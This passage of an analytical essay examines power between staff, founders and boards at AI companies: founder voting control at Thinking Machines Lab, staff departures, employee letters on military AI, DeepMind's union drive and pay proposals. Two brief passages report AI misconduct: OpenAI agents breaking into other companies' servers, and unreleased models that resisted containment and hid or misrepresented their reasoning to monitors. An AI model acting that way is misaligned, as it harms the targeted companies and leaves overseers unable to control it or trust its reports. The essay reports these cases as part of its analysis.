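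The reasons to expect a repeat of November 2023 are at least as strong. The share price would fall before anyone could legally sell. If it dropped by 30 percent, an employee with $3.4 million of stock would lose about $1 million, and the employee's chosen charities would lose too. Recent recruits' unvested shares would fall by the same percentage, and the recruits could not sell those at all.

Staff also know the founders much better than they know the trustees. According to Lichtenberg, the four trustees in office are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". If the trustees said a model was too dangerous and the founders disagreed, staff would have to choose between respected outsiders and founders such as Jared Kaplan,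 the chief science officer, and Christopher Olah, who pioneered research into how neural networks work internally. Employees who voted against the trust could believe they were supporting the mission, as many of OpenAI's staff did when they signed the letter threatening to resign.

Most of the staff would probably follow the founders if they were united, but the trust would have a much better chance if they were split. It takes four founders to cast the Class F vote, and if one or two researchers of Olah's standing sided with the trustees, employees would see that the danger was real. The trustees would need to talk to the founders most likely to agree with them before the directors voted, and have the safety team's findings ready to show every employee the same day, to avoid losing such an ally as OpenAI's board lost Sutskever.

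## Founder control and individual departures at Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence

Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever gave OpenAI's board most of its evidence against Altman in 2023, then signed the letter that helped bring him back. Both have since founded AI companies. Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab, where the reported voting terms let her outvote the rest of the board. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and it is much less clear who could overrule him. Both companies have lost co-founders to larger rivals.

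### Murati's votes

Murati left OpenAI in late 2024, and 20 colleagues went with her, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. By spring 2025 she was close to raising $2 billion from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Citing documents shared with potential investors, The Information reported that the deal would give her a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. According to Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, the founding team would also get shares with 100 times the votes of standard ones. The company declined to comment and the deal had not yet closed, so the final terms may differ.

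Murati has one more vote than all the other directors combined. On a five-member board, she would win 5 to 4 even if the other four all wanted to remove her. Adding directors wouldn't change this, because with *n* other directors she has *n* + 1 of the 2*n* + 1 votes. If Altman had held the same voting power in November 2023, he and Brockman would have had 7 votes against 4 for the directors who dismissed him.

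Shareholders can normally replace directors, so the 100-vote shares matter too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company has 100 million shares.

| Holder | Shares | Votes | Part of the total vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | 15 million | 1,500 million | 36.9% |
| Rest of the founding team | 25 million | 2,500 million | 61.6% |
| Investors and later employees | 60 million | 60 million | 1.5% |

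Investors and later employees own most of Thinking Machines Lab but have almost no say in who runs it. If the founding team's members vote their own shares, together they can outvote Murati and remove her as a director, unless the company's charter guarantees her seat. If they have assigned their votes to her, she casts 98.5 percent of the total and nobody can remove her. Garfinkle does not say which arrangement applies, so it is unclear whether the founding staff could have voted her out.

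Departures could also increase Murati's control. Founders' shares usually vest over several years, like other employees' equity. If colleagues with 15 million of the founding shares left after one year of a four-year schedule, they would forfeit 11.25 million of them. Her portion of the vote would then rise from 37 to 51 percent, without her acquiring any more shares.

Investors had a reason to accept such terms. Don Butler, of the venture capital firm Thomvest, told Garfinkle that a company like Microsoft would probably pay one or two billion dollars to hire Murati and her team, so investors could expect their money back even if the business failed. They would lose that protection if the team left. Nnamdi Okike, of 645 Ventures, objected that a founder who wins every vote leaves the other directors no say in decisions such as whether to sell the company. Investors do have some leverage in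 later funding rounds, when they can ask for a more conventional board if the company is doing badly.

Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation (Wikipedia, *Thinking Machines Lab*). On the reported terms, Murati has the final say on how to balance its public purpose against profit. In June 2026 she argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). She could want laws or regulators to restrain AI companies and keep control of her own without contradicting herself, but her board cannot check her if she disagrees with it.

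### Zoph's dismissal and the resignations

Meta had been trying to hire Murati's staff since 2025. It reportedly offered about $1 billion for the company, and she refused. Palazzolo reports in *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati* that Meta made large offers to several of her researchers that summer, and that all of them declined. In October, however, co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts his reported package at $1.5 billion over six years, more than Meta had offered for the company.

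On 12 January 2026, Barret Zoph, co-founder and chief technology officer, met Murati with other employees. He and two of them asked her to give him more power over decisions. She responded by asking why he had not been doing his job, according to The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

On Wednesday Murati told the whole staff at a meeting that she had fired Zoph. During the meeting two researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, posted separately in the company's Slack that they were quitting. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, soon announced that she had hired all three.

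The two sides disagree about why Zoph lost his job. Murati cited poor performance and speaking with competitors, according to The Information. According to another report, she accused him of "unethical conduct". The Independent reports that she had worried about his productivity for months, after learning of his relationship with a junior colleague who did not report to him. Zoph said the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving" and had never given him performance or unethical conduct as the reason. He called any suggestion otherwise false and defamatory. Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct.

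Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*, a summary of a WIRED report, cites a source who said Murati fired Zoph before she knew he was going to OpenAI. This is consistent with Zoph telling her on Monday that he might leave, since he could have done so without saying where he was going. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) quotes Simo as writing that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks". If so, Zoph had probably been speaking with a competitor, and he already had somewhere to go when he asked for more power. Metz and Schoenholz were probably planning to leave too, so his dismissal may have affected only when they resigned. These accounts don't show whether Murati would have fired him if he had meant to stay.

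### Pay, and shares that staff could sell

Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, left on Thursday, and Guy also went to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes an anonymous former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff, who said the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and described OpenAI's offers as "insane packages". This is one person's account, but Thinking Machines could not pay many people the cash salaries that the largest companies offered. Google and Meta also gave researchers stock that they could sometimes sell within months. OpenAI was not publicly traded, but it arranged regular share sales, and a few weeks earlier it had abolished its wait for vesting, which by then was six months.

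The likelihood of being able to sell stock can matter more than the size of the grant. Suppose a researcher has $20 million of unvested Thinking Machines stock, priced at the company's July 2025 valuation of $12 billion. If the researcher sees a one-in-four chance of selling it at that price and otherwise expects nothing, its expected value is $5 million. A rival could hire the researcher away with $8 million of stock that can be sold soon.

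But Thinking Machines was then seeking money at a $50 billion valuation. If the researcher expected to sell at that price, still with a one-in-four chance, the same grant would be worth about $21 million (ignoring the new shares the company would issue), far more than the rival's $8 million. The decision depended heavily on whether the researcher expected the company to keep growing. Each departure made that harder for colleagues and investors to believe. The Decoder reported that the events had "rattled" some investors, and Kahn and Goldman's source suggested that Simo had seen a chance to disrupt the fundraising.

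Money may not fully explain the departures. Thinking Machines had released only one product, Tinker, a tool for adapting existing AI models to particular tasks, and the same source said some staff had been frustrated about what the company would build next. That problem had apparently eased by January. Kahn and Goldman point out that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz joined Simo's side of OpenAI rather than its research division, which may mean they wanted to work on products. Newer companies may also have had trouble getting enough chips for their researchers.

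### The company after January

More founding members left in the following months. By April Meta had hired five, OpenAI three and Elon Musk's xAI one, according to The Next Web. In *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, a November report on a Russian business site, Стаценко says a third of the team has left. It is unclear whether this means the founding team or the whole staff.

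Murati replaced many of the people she lost. Soumith Chintala became chief technology officer the day Zoph left. He had spent 11 years at Meta and co-created PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models. John Schulman remained chief scientist. A TechCrunch review of LinkedIn profiles, summarised in *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain*, found that the company had hired more people from Meta than from any other employer.

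In July 2026 Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, which Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes as open-weight (others can download and run it). By September the company had at least a few hundred million dollars in annualised revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*. It was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from the chipmaker Nvidia, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. (The $1 billion in the headline is from an early version of the story.) Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026) explains that these figures came from Andreessen Horowitz, which was briefing its own investors. Andreessen Horowitz already owned part of Thinking Machines and had reason to present it favourably.

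A $40 billion valuation would be more than three times Thinking Machines' July 2025 valuation of $12 billion, though well short of the $50 billion Murati sought in late 2025, a price no one had paid. OpenAI's valuation rose slightly less than threefold between its share sales in summer 2025 and August 2026. At $40 billion, Thinking Machines' valuation would have grown about as fast as that of OpenAI, which had hired its departing staff, although the departures may still have hurt the company considerably.

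Zoph left OpenAI again on 19 June, five months after his return, without a public explanation, according to WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026).

### What is known about Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. The company raised $1 billion later that year. In spring 2025, when it reportedly had about 20 employees, another round valued it at $32 billion. It had not released a model by January 2026, and Sutskever had said it might not sell anything until it found a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable.

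It is unclear how SSI's owners divide the votes, how much of the company its staff own or what rights its investors received, so outsiders cannot tell whether its directors or shareholders could remove Sutskever. He may not need special voting rights to stay in charge. Justin Stevens, who runs the investment firm Overlap Holdings, told Garfinkle that such rights sometimes only put in writing that a founder already runs the company, and investors in SSI were paying largely for Sutskever's judgement.

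Gross was SSI's chief executive until the end of June 2025, when he left for Meta's new "superintelligence" effort. Meta had first tried to buy SSI, but Sutskever refused. After Gross left, Sutskever took over as chief executive and later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta.

Meta tried to buy both companies, then hired people from each. A sale could have let all the staff cash out their equity at once. If a controlling founder refuses to sell, staff who wanted the money cannot overrule the decision, but a rival can still pay them to leave.

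Founder control can protect a mission from the staff's financial interests. If SSI's employees wanted to release a product early to raise the value of their shares, and Sutskever had voting power like Murati's, they would have to persuade him or resign. That power would also protect him if he decided to release something dangerous and his safety researchers objected.

### Individual and collective exit

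The staff who signed the November letter mostly wanted to stay at OpenAI, and their threat worked only because so many signed. Someone with a job offer from Meta can leave whether or not their colleagues do, and Meta has reason to keep the talks quiet so that the current employer can't make a better offer. A founder might keep one researcher by offering more stock or a better job, but that won't help keep the next one unless the founder offers them the same.

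Staff at Thinking Machines could still have jointly written to Murati threatening to leave unless she reinstated Zoph or gave up her special vote. But they would have been asking the person they were complaining about, and no other director could have granted the demand over her objection. At OpenAI, staff could lobby four directors separately, and Sutskever changed sides. The closest thing to a collective demand in the reported events at Thinking Machines was a request that Zoph and two colleagues made on the Monday, which concerned one man's authority.

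The departures that followed came with no demands. Murati could not have kept all five people who left that week by changing any one thing, since pay, stock they could not sell, the treatment of Zoph and uncertainty about products might each have mattered to different people. This fits Hirschman's point that managers learn little from exit. Even with interviews and leaked memos, outsiders cannot tell how many of the five objected to how Murati ran the company.

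Staggered departures also give a founder time to respond. The nine founding members who had gone by April left over about six months, so Murati had time to promote Chintala and recruit from Meta. If all nine had resigned at once, she might have had to bargain with them. Because they left separately for three different companies, they could not bargain as a group, even if the company eventually loses just as much expertise.

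Individual departures could still weaken a founder's control through the company's investors. Murati needed to raise several billion dollars in 2026, and investors worried about losing the team could have asked for a board able to overrule her. It is unclear whether they did. If they asked and succeeded, the departures would have helped give Thinking Machines an independent board, although none of the people who left is known to have asked for one.

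## Staff letters without a threat to resign, from Google in 2018 to 2026

In 2018, five years before OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back, Google's staff got their employer to give up a project that helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The Google employees objected to the work itself, and were not defending a popular boss or the value of their shares. Nearly all of them stayed in their jobs. AI company employees have asked their employers for more caution several times since then, with much less success.

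### Project Maven and the pledge Google withdrew

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage, partly to help choose targets. In April 2018 Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", according to the Software Ethics Casebook. They asked him to cancel Google's Maven contract and to enforce a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

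Gizmodo (2018) reported that nearly 4,000 people had signed the letter by May. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then had about 85,000 employees, so the signatories were about 5 percent of the staff. About a dozen people resigned. One of them told Gizmodo they were "less and less impressed" with how managers listened to concerns. Those who left gave up their jobs and any unvested shares, while signing required no comparable sacrifice.

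On 1 June Google's executives told staff that they would not renew the contract. Work would continue until it expired in March 2019, and Google did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts, according to The Intercept (2018). Staff therefore got less than they had asked for, which was for Google to cancel the contract.

Google then published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it removed that pledge from its public website. The principles were company policy, so management could change them without asking anyone.

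Google also made the next protest harder to organise. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed Laura Nolan, a former employee with the same surname who had resigned over Maven. She said Google responded by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Staff had used these to find out what colleagues thought before approaching management. She added that layoffs had weakened tech workers' position, and that employers now thought AI might replace engineers.

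### The letter on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. In late February employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and refuse the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

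The signatories saw that a protest inside one company might fail, because if either Google or OpenAI refused the Pentagon's terms alone, the other could take the work. They wrote that officials were playing on each company's "fear that the other will give in", as quoted in WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*.

More than 200 people had signed the letter by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). A day later WrittenlyHub counted 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI, and by 10 March the total was nearly 900 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 employees that month, so its 93 signatures were about 2 percent of its staff. Google's 573 were about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees, most of whom do not work on AI. More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist,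 Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits, according to The Decoder. Dean had already spoken in support of Anthropic's position.

The letter did not stop OpenAI from making its own deal with the Pentagon, which Altman announced within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. According to a report in The Atlantic, summarised by Hvylya, he was already negotiating when he said earlier that week that OpenAI would also keep its models out of autonomous weapons. Customers then boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

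OpenAI's staff may have helped win limits on surveillance. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to rule out certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, which Google's later contract did not. He warned that clauses OpenAI had not published might undermine this guarantee. It is also hard to say how much was due to staff, because the boycott gave OpenAI reason to fear losing customers even without pressure from employees.

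Unlike most protesters, the signatories had an obvious employer to move to. Anthropic had taken the stance they wanted and was hiring AI researchers. But they did not threaten to go there, and Anthropic is not known to have made them a group offer like the one Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff in 2023.

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon, the government labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged this in court. An OpenAI employee who wanted the company to follow Anthropic's example could reasonably have worried that doing so would reduce the value of their stake. Yet investors raised Anthropic's valuation from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Refusing did not ruin the company, though investors may have valued it even more highly without the dispute.

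### Google DeepMind's staff and the Pentagon deal

Employees of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, have much less money at stake in such disputes because their shares are in Alphabet. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) put Alphabet's value at $4.3 trillion. If a dispute over military work reduced that by $10 billion, someone with $1 million of Alphabet shares would lose about $2,300. Even if DeepMind accounted for a tenth of Alphabet's value and a staff revolt halved DeepMind's value, the same person would lose only $50,000.

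Google employees' shares give them little reason either to keep quiet or to join a protest. In November 2023, an OpenAI employee who didn't care about Altman still had a large equity stake to protect by signing the staff letter. A DeepMind researcher with no strong view on military work has no such financial motive to sign a colleague's letter.

In late April 2026, word leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed an open letter asking management to refuse, but Google signed the deal anyway. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. A few days later, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about 1,000 signatures, which is about half a percent of Alphabet's staff. The researcher also said that many colleagues had not heard of the deal or the letter, because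 Google had never clearly announced that it was negotiating.

The low number is therefore poor evidence of how many objected. But job security seems to move more of Google's staff to act than military work does. That July, TechSpot reported that more than 4,500 employees had signed a petition for layoff protections, over four times as many as had signed against the Pentagon deal.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called it "shameful". He said that under the deal Google could not veto how the military used Gemini and had agreed to change its safety filters at the government's request. The contract says that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording did not bind the Pentagon.

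Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had worked on power grids, stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). In her parting letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human". She also published her employment contract, which contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement.

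Her disclosure had a quicker effect than any of the petitions. Other DeepMind staff challenged the clause, and within weeks Google said it would ease the terms for new recruits, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company was also looking to amend existing contracts. Google could do this easily because it did not have to give up a customer. The Pentagon contract that led Liguori to leave did not change.

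### The union effort

In early May 2026, DeepMind's London staff also asked Google to recognise two trade unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. This method does not depend on management's goodwill. The staff wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its 2018 pledge on weapons. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a personal right to refuse work on moral grounds.

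The widely reported figure of 98 percent support comes from a vote by only CWU members at DeepMind, and the number of members is not public, according to Nolan (2026) in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Nobody had yet asked the rest of the staff.

The unions gave Google ten working days to recognise them or agree to mediated talks, after which they could begin a legal process to force recognition. Google declined to recognise them voluntarily but offered to meet through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. British law gave the staff some of the leverage that OpenAI's staff got by threatening to resign. Google had to respond because ignoring the request would have had consequences, and nobody had to risk their job or shares.

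By the start of December, the staff expected a ballot soon of about 1,200 people in London. Under rules set out in the British government's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, a union now needs only a simple majority of the votes cast. Before April 2026 it also needed the support of 40 percent of the staff, which would have meant 480 votes at DeepMind. If half the office votes, 301 votes are now enough. The organisers hope for a higher turnout, presumably because management could more easily dismiss a union that only a quarter of the office had voted for.

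Winning union recognition would not give DeepMind staff much say over military contracts. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's managers argue staff may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company takes. The law largely supports the managers. A union that wins recognition through the statutory process can insist on bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, but it can bargain over other matters only if the employer agrees.

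The union could still organise a strike. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their models need continuous maintenance, though she did not think one was close. The CWU has talked about "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini. British law protects strikers only when a dispute is mainly about their own employment. A demand for a personal right to refuse military work would probably be covered, but a demand that Google leave the Pentagon contract might not. DeepMind's offices outside London could presumably keep Gemini running for a while if staff in London went on strike.

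DeepMind's researchers have some advantages over most of Google's engineers. Steinhorn reports that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years and that its managers worry about people leaving. The researchers have the same scarce skills that gave OpenAI's researchers their power in 2023, but DeepMind's staff have not threatened to leave together.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 staff addressed a request for caution to the US government rather than their employers. A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

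The statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July. Its signatories asked the government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 people signed on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324.

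The 394 signatories from OpenAI were between 5 and 9 percent of its staff, depending on how far the company had got with its plan to grow from 4,500 people to 8,000 during the year. Either way, this was a larger share of its staff than had signed the letter about the Pentagon.

Supporting the statement carried little risk. Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, all signed it. OpenAI published a supportive reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company agreed that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future" and said it hoped to contribute to government-led work.

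Writing to the government made sense because a government can require every company in its territory to slow down together. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, so even executives who want to slow down have reason not to go first. But the letter asked employers for nothing, so they could agree with it without changing their plans. Company leaders have since made more definite proposals. In November, for example, Altman promoted his chief scientist's plan for industry-wide limits on AI development. The staff probably did not persuade them, since several of those leaders had signed the letter themselves.

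### Fears about unreleased models

Some employees were already doing more than asking for tools that might be useful later. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

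Two dozen sources are a lot for a news report, but too few to show how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the sources gave technical reasons for their fears, and Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Several of them feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

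OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It also argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a fair objection to the most obvious demand staff could make, a promise not to release a model. Such a promise would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into other companies' servers, because they did so during an internal test.

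Anthropic's staff could also have lost money by pressing such a demand in public. The company had been listed for only five days when Mills published her report. An employee with 50,000 shares, worth about $6 million in early December, would lose $1.2 million if the share price fell 20 percent because Anthropic could not sell its best models.

### How the letters differ from the November letter

| Protest | Main demand | Deadline | Exit for the whole group | Likely effect on signatories' shares if it succeeded |
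|---|---|---|---|---|
| November letter, 2023 | Replace the board and reinstate Altman | "Imminently" | Microsoft | Large gain |
| Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract and ban weapons work | None | None | Very small |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Refuse two military uses | None | None, though individuals could apply to Anthropic | Very small at Google, possible loss at OpenAI |
| Letter on Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Refuse the deal | None | None | Very small |
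| DeepMind union request, 2026 | Recognise the unions | Ten working days | None | Very small |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Government help to build tools for slowing AI | None | None | Possible loss if companies later slowed down |

A clear demand is not enough for a staff letter to succeed. The staff who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" asked OpenAI and Google to refuse two specific uses of AI, which is clearer than much of the November letter, but both companies made deals with the Pentagon anyway. A clear demand is probably still necessary. The employees Mills described could not easily have written a joint letter, because someone who wants all training to stop would not sign the same demand as someone who wants a better safety test.

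The Maven protest succeeded although the signatories set no deadline, had no way to leave as a group, and had almost no money at stake. The most likely explanation is that Google had little to lose by giving in, since it only had to let one contract expire within a year. By 2026, Google had seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, while Google's main competitors accepted them.

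The calculation used earlier for OpenAI's board also works here. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google's managers in 2018 rated keeping both Maven and their engineers at 100, giving up Maven at 95, and keeping Maven but losing many engineers at 0. They should have given up the contract once the chance of losing many engineers passed (100 − 95) / 100, or 5 percent. A dozen resignations might have been enough to suggest that much risk. If they rated refusing the Pentagon in 2026 at only 50, the chance had to pass 50 percent before they should refuse. The same petition could therefore succeed in one year and fail in another.

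Staff who want more caution have a harder time finding a credible alternative employer. In November 2023 Microsoft was ready to spend billions on OpenAI's researchers because it wanted them to keep building powerful models. Few employers would pay as much for a team that wanted to build such models more slowly. Anthropic was a natural destination for people who objected to military uses, but anyone who thinks Anthropic's own models are too dangerous would have to go elsewhere.

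Resigning over safety could do some good even if the threat to resign had failed, because a company that lost the people who train its strongest models would have to slow down. But rivals might hire those people, or the company might replace them with others who worry less about safety. Employees who stayed in their jobs but refused to work on a particular model would avoid both problems, and they would keep their unvested shares unless the company dismissed them. DeepMind's organisers are asking for the right to refuse military work, but no group at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have asked for the right to refuse work on an unsafe model.

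## Proposals for changing the balance between staff and boards

Some proposals would make it easier for directors to act against their staff's wishes, mostly by reducing what staff would lose as a result. Others would give employees who want more caution a safer way to press for it than a public letter. A change made for one of these purposes often affects the other.

A hypothetical case helps to compare the proposals. A mission board at a company with 1,000 employees and a value of $100 billion dismisses a popular chief executive two weeks before a share sale. The buyers withdraw, and investors now value the company at $50 billion. One employee is an engineer who joined two years ago on $900,000 a year, two-thirds of it in equity. The engineer's four-year grant was worth $2.4 million at the start and $4.8 million on the day of the dismissal, when half had vested. The engineer had planned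 to sell $1 million of stock, but the sale is off and the grant has lost $2.4 million of its value on paper.

### Why a written mission may not hold

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies abandon their social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains their reasoning. A bidder offers a high price for a company because the bidder plans to make it "dirty", for example by polluting more. Shareholders who dislike pollution sell anyway, since one small holding will not decide the outcome and they do not feel responsible for it. The directors foresee this and make the company dirty themselves to keep the bidder away.

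Hart and Zingales suggested remedies such as shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. These take power from shareholders, so they do little to limit the power of employees and suppliers, whom the *Harvard Law Review* chapter considers the greater threat at AI companies. Like shareholders, employees may feel little responsibility for a collective decision. An employee who suspects that the board is right can still sign a letter against it, because the 600th signature will not change the outcome.

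The law professor Roberto Tallarita drew a similar lesson from OpenAI within weeks of Altman's return. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), he argued that however strictly a company binds itself, its employees can take their knowledge to a company that is not bound. Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell, an online law journal, explains that Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI by hiring its staff, without paying its shareholders. Tallarita also thought that a company with an airtight ban on pursuing profit would lose investors to companies that left the matter vague.

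Even directors who want only what is best for society may give in to an investor's threat. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) imagines a startup whose product is worth *V* to society. A safety feature would add 10 to that value, but an investor threatens to cut off funding, which would close the company, unless it releases the product at once.

- If *V* is −15, the directors refuse. The threat changes nothing, because the product would do harm even with the feature.
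- If *V* is −5, they let the company close, and society loses a product that would have been worth 5 with the feature.
- If *V* is 5, they release the product without the feature, because 5 is better than nothing, although society could have had 15.

If staff threatened to leave, conscientious directors would reinstate a fired chief executive if they thought the company would still do more good under that person than with no staff. Weiss argues that only "fundamentalists", people determined to minimise risk at all costs, would refuse, and that they would also block products that do more good than harm.

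These arguments are better at explaining how a mission could fail than at showing how often it does. Weiss acknowledges that OpenAI and Anthropic are too small a sample to generalise from. Still, the arguments suggest that rewriting a charter will not be enough if the people the company needs have the same reasons as before to oppose it. *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) makes the related point that a company's stated purpose does not bind it the way its structure does.

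### Changing how the company pays its staff

The table shows what the engineer would lose in the imagined event under different kinds of pay.

| Pay | Engineer's loss | Effect on recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equity | $2.4 million | None |
| Cash only | Nothing | The company needs $600,000 more cash a year for each person |
| Stake capped at $3 million | $0.6 million | The engineer has given up $1.8 million of gains |
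| Stake capped at $50 million | $2.4 million | Very small |
| Regular sales, with half the vested stock already sold | $1.8 million | Helpful |
| Guaranteed sale of $1 million | $1.9 million | Helpful |
| Half the stake pledged to charity | $1.2 million, and the charity loses as much | Appeals to some people |

Paying everyone in cash removes the loss, but it would cost $600 million a year for the 1,000 employees, assuming candidates value cash and equity equally. Someone who expects the stock to double would want up to $1.2 million in cash to replace $600,000 of equity. Staff loyal to the chief executive could also resign more easily, since they would have no unvested shares to give up. The Market Basket walkout shows that employees without shares will fight for a boss they like.

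*Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, proposes the cheaper option of replacing equity with cash only for the employees who judge whether a model is safe to release, because they now risk losing a great deal of money if they warn that it is unsafe. If 50 of the 1,000 employees had this job, the extra cost would be $30 million a year. The other 950 would have as much reason as before to oppose the dismissal, but the directors could consult 50 people whose advice did not depend on the share price.

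The main objection, from a commenter on the post, is that a warning carries more weight when the person giving it stands to lose money. Colleagues may also be more willing to accept a costly decision from someone who is paid the same way they are. Another commenter replied that a company whose response depends on how the person is paid has a broken system for managing risk. The first commenter agreed but did not expect companies to have a sound system, and on balance still favoured cash.

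A cap on the value of each stake protects the engineer from a fall in the company's value only if the cap is well below the stake's current value, but a cap that low also deters recruits the most. A cap near the current value can make things worse. In another of Weiss's examples, a shareholder owns half of a company worth $100 million, and a safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million or cut it to $90 million. Without a cap, the shareholder's expected gain is $2.5 million. With a cap of $50 million, the shareholder would gain nothing from the rise but still lose $5 million from the fall, an expected loss of $2.5 million.

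The same would happen if the directors had found a promising successor. Suppose the dismissal was equally likely to move the company's value to $160 billion or $60 billion. An engineer with an uncapped stake would gain $480,000 on average, but one whose stake was capped at $4.8 million would lose $960,000. Such a cap would give staff a reason to oppose even a dismissal that investors welcomed.

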